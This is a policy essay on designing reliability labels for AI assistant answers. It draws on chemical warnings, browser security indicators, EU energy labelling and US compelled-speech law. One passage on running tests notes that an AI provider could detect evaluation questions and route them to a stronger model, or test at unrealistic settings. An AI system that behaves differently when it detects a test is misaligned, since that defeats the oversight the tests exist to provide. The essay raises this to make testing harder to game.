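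A shopper can't tell from a general warning whether she faces a serious exposure or the company added the warning out of legal caution. California has tried to make its warnings more informative. Since 2018, the standard full-length product warning has had to name at least one chemical, and the state has since extended this requirement to the short version, with a transition period until 2028. The warning law has also led some manufacturers to remove listed chemicals, so it can protect people who never read the warnings.

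AI providers could face similar incentives. The proposed Senior Chatbot Protection Act would allow a $50,000 fine for each knowing or reckless failure to show a high-stakes warning. To avoid fines, a provider might put the warning on every answer that mentioned money or health. The bill would need to limit unnecessary warnings as well as penalise missing ones.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking over five days and found that people paid less attention to a computer security warning each time they saw it. Their attention only partly recovered overnight. In a three-week field experiment, people installing phone apps also became less likely to heed warnings about risky permissions. The decline was much smaller when the warnings varied in appearance.

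That remedy is hard to apply to a common label, which is supposed to look the same everywhere. A regulator could standardise the symbol but let the sentence beside it vary. That sentence could then give readers new information, such as "This dose comes from a 2011 leaflet", instead of repeating "AI can make mistakes".

People heed some warnings and dismiss others. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Users dismissed fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malware and phishing (the use of fake websites to steal passwords). But they dismissed 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates, compared with 33% of Firefox's. Certificate warnings were often false alarms. Akhawe and Felt suggested that Chrome users saw more of them because Firefox could remember a user's decision to trust a site.

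False alarms could become a bigger problem as AI improves. Suppose a system flags 90% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones. If 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it flags 180 of them and 80 correct ones, so 69% of its warnings are justified. If the assistant improves until only 10 answers are wrong, the same system flags 9 of them and 99 correct ones. Only 8% of its warnings are then justified, and users would have good reason to ignore them. To keep the warnings credible, providers would need to reduce false alarms as fast as errors.

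### The padlock and what it didn't certify

For years, web browsers displayed a padlock beside the address of any site with an encrypted connection. The padlock meant that outsiders couldn't easily read or alter what passed between the user and the site, not that the site's owner was honest. A fraudster could register an address resembling a bank's, get a free certificate and have the same padlock as the bank.

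In 2023, Google announced that Chrome would replace the padlock with a neutral icon of two sliders. It had found in 2021 that only 11% of study participants correctly understood the padlock's precise meaning. Google added that nearly all phishing sites used encrypted connections, so they had the padlock too. The icon was more useful when encryption was rare, but it no longer helped people tell sites apart once almost every site was encrypted. Google studied what people understood, so its finding doesn't show that the sliders made anyone safer.

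A certificate with stricter requirements could also mislead people. Some browsers used to display a company's legal name in the address bar if the company had proved its identity. In 2017, the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a firm called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and obtained such a certificate. Browsers then displayed the same name for his site as for the payments company Stripe. The label was accurate, since his firm had that name, but a customer would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Chrome moved these names out of the address bar in 2019.

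A "source found" badge on an AI answer could mislead readers, because a real source can still be wrong. The best remedy is probably narrower wording. "The linked page contains this figure" is less elegant than a green tick but harder to mistake for a guarantee that the figure is correct. Comprehension tests like those used for safety signs could show whether readers still misread it that way.

### Marking every answer or only the doubtful ones

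When Google removed the padlock from Chrome, it kept the "Not secure" warning for sites without encryption. Marking only these sites works because Chrome can check every connection, so no warning means the connection is encrypted. An AI assistant may be unable to assess some of its answers, such as a long explanation with no single source. If it marks only the answers it finds doubtful, readers can't tell whether an unmarked answer passed the assessment or was never assessed.

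Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. It assesses 700 and finds 100 of them doubtful, of which 45 are wrong. Of the 600 that pass, 15 are wrong. Of the 300 it can't assess, 40 are wrong.

| What the assistant marks | Marks per 1,000 answers | What no mark means | Wrong among unmarked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful answers | 100 | Passed or not assessed | 55 of 900 (6.1%) |
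| Doubtful and unassessed answers | 400 | Passed | 15 of 600 (2.5%) |
| Every answer | 1,000 | Every answer has a mark | None unmarked |

If the assistant marks only doubtful answers, someone who asks 20 questions a day sees about two marks. But the unmarked answers include one group with a 2.5% error rate and another with 13.3%, and she can't tell them apart. If the assistant marks everything, she can distinguish all three groups but sees 20 marks, most of which indicate no problem. The middle option, which marks the two less reliable groups, gives her the same information with eight marks, provided she knows the rule. Pennycook and colleagues' results suggest that many people would assume unmarked answers were sound, which is roughly correct under this rule but not when the assistant marks only doubtful answers.

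The middle option, marking only the answers that don't pass, depends on every provider following it. In a voluntary scheme, an unmarked answer might come from a provider that never joined, and users would probably assume it had passed. A voluntary scheme would therefore do better to mark every answer from its members, even though people would notice each mark less. A compulsory scheme could leave the answers that passed unmarked.

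Providers could also reserve their most forceful warnings for doubtful answers to high-stakes questions. If 5% of questions were high-stakes and 10% of answers were doubtful, and the two were unrelated, about one answer in 200 would be both. Someone who asked 20 questions a day would get one roughly every ten days. The assistant could require the user to confirm reading a specific warning before showing that answer, and use a small grey mark for the rest. An interruption every ten days is much less likely to become routine than one on every answer about health.

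## Who would set, check and update a common label

A forceful warning every ten days helps only if somebody has decided which questions are high-stakes, measured how often each assistant gets them wrong and caught the providers that exaggerate. Governments could leave these jobs to the providers, give them to accredited testers (independent laboratories whose competence an official body has confirmed), or set up a public body. The best case to learn from is the European Union's energy label, the A-to-G scale on fridges and washing machines, because appliances, like AI models, keep improving. Its history suggests that providers can run routine tests, but that a public body should choose the questions, make surprise checks and control the scale. In the United States, the Constitution also limits what the government can make a company say on a label.

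### Choosing the topics and thresholds

The European Commission sets the energy classes for each kind of product after studying the market, developing a test and consulting companies and consumer groups. The labels it revised in 2019 took four to five years, according to the European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2026). The European Court of Auditors' *EU action on Ecodesign and Energy Labelling* (2020) reports longer times, with six years for refrigerators and eight for televisions and monitors.

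AI providers could agree on topics and thresholds in weeks, but each would favour the topics its assistant handles well. Accredited testers know how to measure accuracy, but they have no authority to decide how much risk a patient should accept, and they would earn more from a complicated test. A public body is slow but is the best choice. It could save time by keeping the topics and the meaning of each grade the same for several years and changing only the questions.

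A poor test can invalidate a whole label. Dyson, which makes bagless vacuum cleaners, argued that the EU's vacuum cleaner label misled shoppers because the test methods were inadequate. The EU's General Court annulled the label in 2018, and the Commission is still preparing a replacement.

### Running the tests

Manufacturers mostly test their own appliances and declare the class themselves. Only boilers need third-party certification. A test in an accredited laboratory typically costs €1,000 to €10,000 per model, and the EU's product registry holds about two million models, so testing every one would cost at least €2 billion.

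There are far fewer AI assistants, so independent testing is more realistic. If an expert can mark 20 answers an hour for £60, a test with 2,000 questions each on medicine, law and money would cost £18,000 to mark. Ten experts could finish in a week. Marking tests for 30 assistants, with four new versions of each a year, would cost about £2.2 million a year.

| Who runs the test | Cost per version | Speed | Incentive to cheat |
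|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Lowest, since it already tests its models | Ready at launch | Strong |
| Accredited tester | About £18,000 plus a profit | About a week | Weaker, but the tester wants repeat business |
| Public body | About £18,000 plus permanent staff | About a week, or months if it has a backlog | Weakest, though politicians may press it to favour local companies |

A regulator could reduce the accredited tester's incentive by assigning testers at random, so that a provider couldn't shop around for a lenient one.

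Even a test run honestly can mislead if its conditions are unrealistic. The European Court of Auditors describes a study which found that laboratories test dishwashers on the Eco programme, which people use only 18% of the time, and test fridge-freezers with the doors shut and no food inside. In a small sample, dishwashers used 6% to 73% more energy on other programmes. The study also showed that manufacturers could fit devices that detect a test and improve the result.

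Tests of air conditioners have a similar problem. Laboratories run some of them at compressor settings that the manufacturer specifies and that don't apply in a home, according to the *EEPLIANT3 Publishable Report* (2024) from PROSAFE, a European forum for officials who check products. An AI provider could likewise use a higher reasoning setting in the test than free users get, or send any question that looked like a test to a better model. Testers should therefore use ordinary accounts at default settings and mix the official questions with everyday ones.

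### Checking products on the market

Because companies declare their own energy classes, national authorities have to check them afterwards. PROSAFE coordinated the largest joint check, in which 24 authorities examined six groups of products between 2019 and 2024. According to the European Commission, 43% of the 265 products sent to a laboratory had energy performance problems beyond the permitted tolerance.

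The 43% figure can't be taken as the share of all energy labels that are false, because the authorities deliberately chose suspicious models. It also seems to come mainly from first tests, some of which didn't hold up. When a model failed, an authority could test three more units. For air conditioners, dryers and water heaters, authorities retested 17 models and confirmed the failure in 10. Only one of the six retested air conditioners failed again, and PROSAFE calls the variation "puzzling". The failures also covered more than energy use. All 30 tumble dryers met the efficiency requirements, but 12 failed on something else, such as how damp the clothes were at the end.

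In 2019, the Commission estimated that 10–25% of products across the whole market broke the energy rules in some way, and that this lost about a tenth of the possible energy savings. The auditors pointed out that the Commission couldn't break these figures down.

Countries put very different amounts of effort into checking. Germany inspected 73,000 products in 2024, while some countries inspected between 10 and 100, mostly by looking at documents or shop displays. The auditors found that France checked the energy class of fewer than ten products a year in a laboratory, while Sweden tested about 70. Doing so few checks seems a false economy, since a Nordic study estimated that each euro spent on them saved €13 through better energy efficiency.

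AI assistants should be easier to check than appliances such as boilers, because an inspector doesn't have to buy three units to test. One country's results would also be useful to neighbouring countries that get the same version in the same language. Rival providers could test a label they suspect is wrong and send the regulator the results. The regulator would still need to repeat the test with new questions before punishing anyone, because a model can score badly by chance, just as an air conditioner can.

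### Correcting a false label

European Union law lets an authority order a supplier to correct a label, and restrict or withdraw the product if the supplier refuses. The authority can also recover the cost of testing the product. Contacting suppliers is sometimes enough to get faults corrected. After authorities wrote to the suppliers of 88 water heaters and tanks with faulty documents, the suppliers corrected 42 of them.

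The campaign on air conditioners and fans led to 13 fines worth just €46,600 in total, and the largest was €8,000. Suppose an inflated badge brings an AI provider 100,000 extra subscribers at £15 a month, and the provider has a one in ten chance of being caught. The fine would have to exceed £15 million to make one month of cheating unprofitable.

A provider can correct a wrong badge on every screen within hours, but it has little reason to tell users about the mistake. An accredited tester can withdraw its certificate but can't order the provider to notify users, so a public body with legal powers is needed. That body could require the provider to use chat histories to find and contact everyone who received a wrongly marked answer about, for example, stopping a medicine.

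### How A became A+++, and then C

The first EU energy labels appeared on refrigerators in 1994, with a scale from A to G. Refrigerators' energy consumption has since fallen by more than 60%. As they improved, the EU added A+, A++ and A+++ above the old A in 2010 instead of raising the standard for an A. *European Union Re-scales Energy Label*, by the efficient-appliance organisation CLASP, reports that almost all products were soon rated A or higher and that "A+++" motivated buyers less than a plain "A" had. Shoppers found it harder to tell good products from bad ones, and manufacturers had less reason to improve.

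The EU decided in 2017 to return its energy labels to an A to G scale. The new labels for fridges, dishwashers, washing machines and televisions reached shops on 1 March 2021, and those for lamps followed six months later. The European Commission (2020) explained that an A+++ fridge could become a C and an A++ dishwasher an E without any change in the appliance. It left the new A class empty at first to give manufacturers something to aim for.

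Suppliers had to provide both the old and new labels for four months before the switch, and shops then had 14 working days to replace the old ones. The European Commission cites research in which people were willing to pay more for top-rated refrigerators when they saw the new label than when they saw the old one, but not when they saw both together. An AI regulator should therefore keep any period in which both versions of a label are shown short.

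The law also requires the Commission to review a label once 30% of the units sold are in class A, or 50% are in A and B, if it expects the technology to improve further. It then has 36 months to present its study. It is supposed to set each scale so that most models take at least ten years to reach A, but 90% of registered washing machine models reached A within six years. By contrast, a quarter of screen models are still in G. Since officials misjudged washing machines this badly, they would probably struggle to predict how quickly AI will improve.

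The registry also doesn't collect sales figures, although the trigger depends on units sold. An AI regulator should collect the data needed for its own trigger, such as the share of answers that get each grade.

### What a crowded top grade still tells users

Suppose grade A means that an answer has at least a 95% chance of being right, and models improve until 900 of every 1,000 answers get an A. If 15 of those 900 answers are wrong, and 25 of the other 100, the error rate is 4% overall, 1.7% for answers graded A and 25% for the rest. An A has then lost most of its value because it barely changes the error rate a user should expect, but a lower grade is still a useful warning.

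Suppose the regulator splits the crowded grade at 99%. The new top grade goes to 600 answers, of which 3 are wrong, and the second grade to 300, of which 12 are wrong. A user with time to check 400 answers would start with the 100 doubtful ones and find 25 errors. On the old scale, she would have to choose the other 300 at random from the As and would find about 5 more. On the new scale, she would check the second grade and find 12 more, for a total of 37 of the 40 errors instead of about 30.

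Moving the thresholds for each grade works better for fridges than for AI answers. A fridge's grade is mainly for comparing it with other fridges on sale, so changing an A+++ to a C does no harm. A patient who consults an AI wants to know the chance that its answer is wrong, and that chance stays the same when rival models improve. If an A meant that 95% of answers were correct last year and means 99% now, she may overestimate the reliability of an answer she saved last year. A label on an answer should therefore give the figure, as in "About 98 in 100 answers with this label were correct in tests". A regulator could keep letters for grading whole assistants and move those thresholds every year or two.

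Frequent new models are a bigger problem than crowding. If a provider replaces its model every four months, it will release and replace nine models during the 36 months the EU allows for a review. Even if an official test took only three months from each launch, the result would apply to the provider's current model for only one month in every four.

A short check at each launch would help. The regulator could ask the new version 200 secret questions, which would take an expert about ten hours to mark. If the pass mark were 184, a version whose accuracy had fallen from 95% to 90% would fail about four times in five, while one still at 95% would fail about one time in 40. A version that passed could keep the old label until it took the full test, and one that failed would lose the label until then.

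### What American law lets a label say

In the United States, a company could challenge a compulsory label under the First Amendment, which also protects the right not to speak. The main exception comes from *Zauderer* (1985), a Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. Under *Zauderer*, the government can require a business to disclose information if the disclosure is purely factual and uncontroversial, and the requirement is justified and not unduly burdensome. For other compelled statements, the government must usually show at least that the rule directly advances a substantial public interest and goes no further than it needs to. Under the strictest test, the interest must be "compelling".

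A Texas food law shows how a label can fail. From 2027, it would require products with any of 44 ingredients to carry a warning that the ingredient is "not recommended for human consumption" by the appropriate authority in Australia, Canada, the EU or the UK. Haynes Boone's *An Update on Warnings on Texas Food Labels* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $50,000 per product per day. Four trade associations sued, and in February a federal court barred the state from enforcing the warning against them and their members while the case continues.

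In its *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas found that the strictest First Amendment test probably applied because the state had scripted the warning word for word. Texas hadn't made a clear case that the law could pass that test. The more lenient *Zauderer* test didn't apply because the warning was controversial. The court accepted that Texas had a substantial interest in public health, but found that the law would also fail the intermediate test, because the state could have run its own advertising campaign and hadn't shown that one wouldn't work. The court did not decide whether the warning was false or misleading.

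The ruling is only preliminary, and Texas had made no real argument for using *Zauderer*. The state wants lighter review on appeal, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which opposes the law. The appeal was still pending in August, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *American Beverage Association v. Paxton* (2026) recorded a new brief against the law.

A California law that requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data has fared better in court so far. Elon Musk's xAI challenged it, but a federal judge refused to block it in March (The Volokh Conspiracy, *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, 2026). On appeal, xAI wants courts to limit *Zauderer* to disclosures that prevent deception in advertising, or to speech that "proposes a commercial transaction". The Institute for Law & AI warns that this limit would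 call many proposed AI transparency rules into question. California replies in its brief that the law gives consumers facts for choosing between products, which it calls "classic commercial speech" (quoted in MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026).

Whether a reliability label would survive depends heavily on its wording:

- "This assistant answered 910 of 1,000 official tax questions correctly" would probably pass. It reports a test result, and anyone can repeat the test.
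- "About 9 in 10 answers with this label were correct in tests" has a good chance for the same reason, if the provider has done the tests.
- "85% confidence" is riskier. A provider could argue that the figure isn't a fact, since it can change greatly with the method of measurement, so the law would need to name one.
- A red E or the word "unreliable" would be the hardest to defend, because it makes the company express the government's opinion of its own product.

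If xAI wins, a provider could also challenge a score beside every answer by arguing that *Zauderer* doesn't apply to a label on, for example, an answer about chest pain, because that answer doesn't propose a sale. The Texas ruling suggests that a government can avoid this problem by publishing its own table of error rates, since that doesn't make any company say anything.

American regulators also need clear legal authority to update a label. In August 2026, a federal appeals court upheld a delay to new picture warnings on cigarettes. The court agreed with tobacco companies that the Food and Drug Administration had probably exceeded its narrow power to adjust existing warnings when it created two new ones, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Backs Delay Of FDA's 11-Warning Cigarette Rule*. A law on AI labels should therefore state that the regulator can change the questions, thresholds and wording.

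### Existing rules that could do some of the work

Illinois will have the closest thing to an inspection system. Its law is the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. The audits start in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit is too slow to certify each new model, but an auditor could check whether a provider had tested every version at default settings and reported all the results. Legislators would have to add this task, because the law covers the safety of powerful models, not the accuracy of, for example, tax advice. They would also need another way to cover smaller companies that build apps on those models.

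In Europe, standards bodies could write the test. EU energy law presumes that a manufacturer has measured a product correctly if it followed an official European standard, so the company doesn't have to defend its method to each inspector. An AI standard could extend the same presumption to a provider that used the prescribed questions and marking rules. But the standards for the AI Act's existing duties are already late, and a reliability test would have to come after them.

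Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, argues that AI standards should differ by industry and should compare an AI system's risks with what would happen without it, not with zero risk. A health chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time looks dangerous compared with a perfect doctor, but it may be an improvement for someone who would otherwise rely on a web search. This is a good argument for setting thresholds by topic, but a bank and a clinic could still report their results in the same way.

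Governments could agree on such a test before they agree on a symbol. With chemicals they agreed on symbols first, and their labels still differed decades later. If they start with the test, each country can choose its own colours and thresholds and still use the others' results. Countries could share most medical questions, but each would need its own on tax and employment law.

Governments have made some progress on the easier problem of marking content as AI-made. Miller (2026), in *California, EU align on AI transparency standards to verify content*, reports that California and the EU have collaborated on tamper-evident "nutrition labels" for such content. Speakers at the event she covered expected these labels to become a global standard in practice. But the labels record where content came from, so the two governments didn't have to agree on what makes an answer correct.

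### Apps built on another company's model

Many chatbots run on a model that another company built. A small firm might take a large developer's model, add its own instructions and tax guidance, and sell the result to self-employed plumbers. The guidance could make the app more accurate than the original model, or less accurate if it is out of date. The developer's test results therefore can't be assumed to apply to the app, which the developer may never see.

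Yoo points out that standards can settle which company in such a chain does which job. Under the simplest rule, whoever offers the assistant to the public is responsible for its label, and the developer must supply test results and announce changes to the model. The app's provider may also need data that the developer withholds, such as token probabilities.

Energy labels show how a common label can fail when companies share responsibility for it. *Energy labels missing from EU retailers’ pages, less efficient products affected*, in The Brussels Times, explains that manufacturers must supply an accurate label and retailers must display it. When authorities checked 95 online shops that sold air conditioners, all of them broke the rules. Large online marketplaces often cooperate in removing illegal products, but they are not themselves required to display the label. App stores could leave a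 similar gap for AI unless the law requires them to display the common label.

A full test costing £18,000 is trivial for Google, but it could put a three-person company that makes a tax app out of business. A regulator could let the company rely on the AI model developer's results for general questions and test the app only on tax, which would cost £6,000. It could also exempt apps with few users, except those that give medical or legal advice.

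Open-weight models are even harder to label because their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download the model, alter it and run it on their own computer. A company that offers an altered version to the public is a provider and can be responsible for the label like any other. But when a student runs a model on her laptop, no provider tests it, and the original developer can't correct a label or withdraw the model. A regulator could ask the developer to publish test results for the version it released, with a digital fingerprint of the file so that users can check whether theirs is the same.

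An altered copy wouldn't match the fingerprint, so it would have no label. If a scheme left answers unmarked when they passed the assessment, answers from the student's laptop would appear to have passed too. Such a scheme would need a visible sign that an assistant belongs to it, even if most of the assistant's answers carried no mark.
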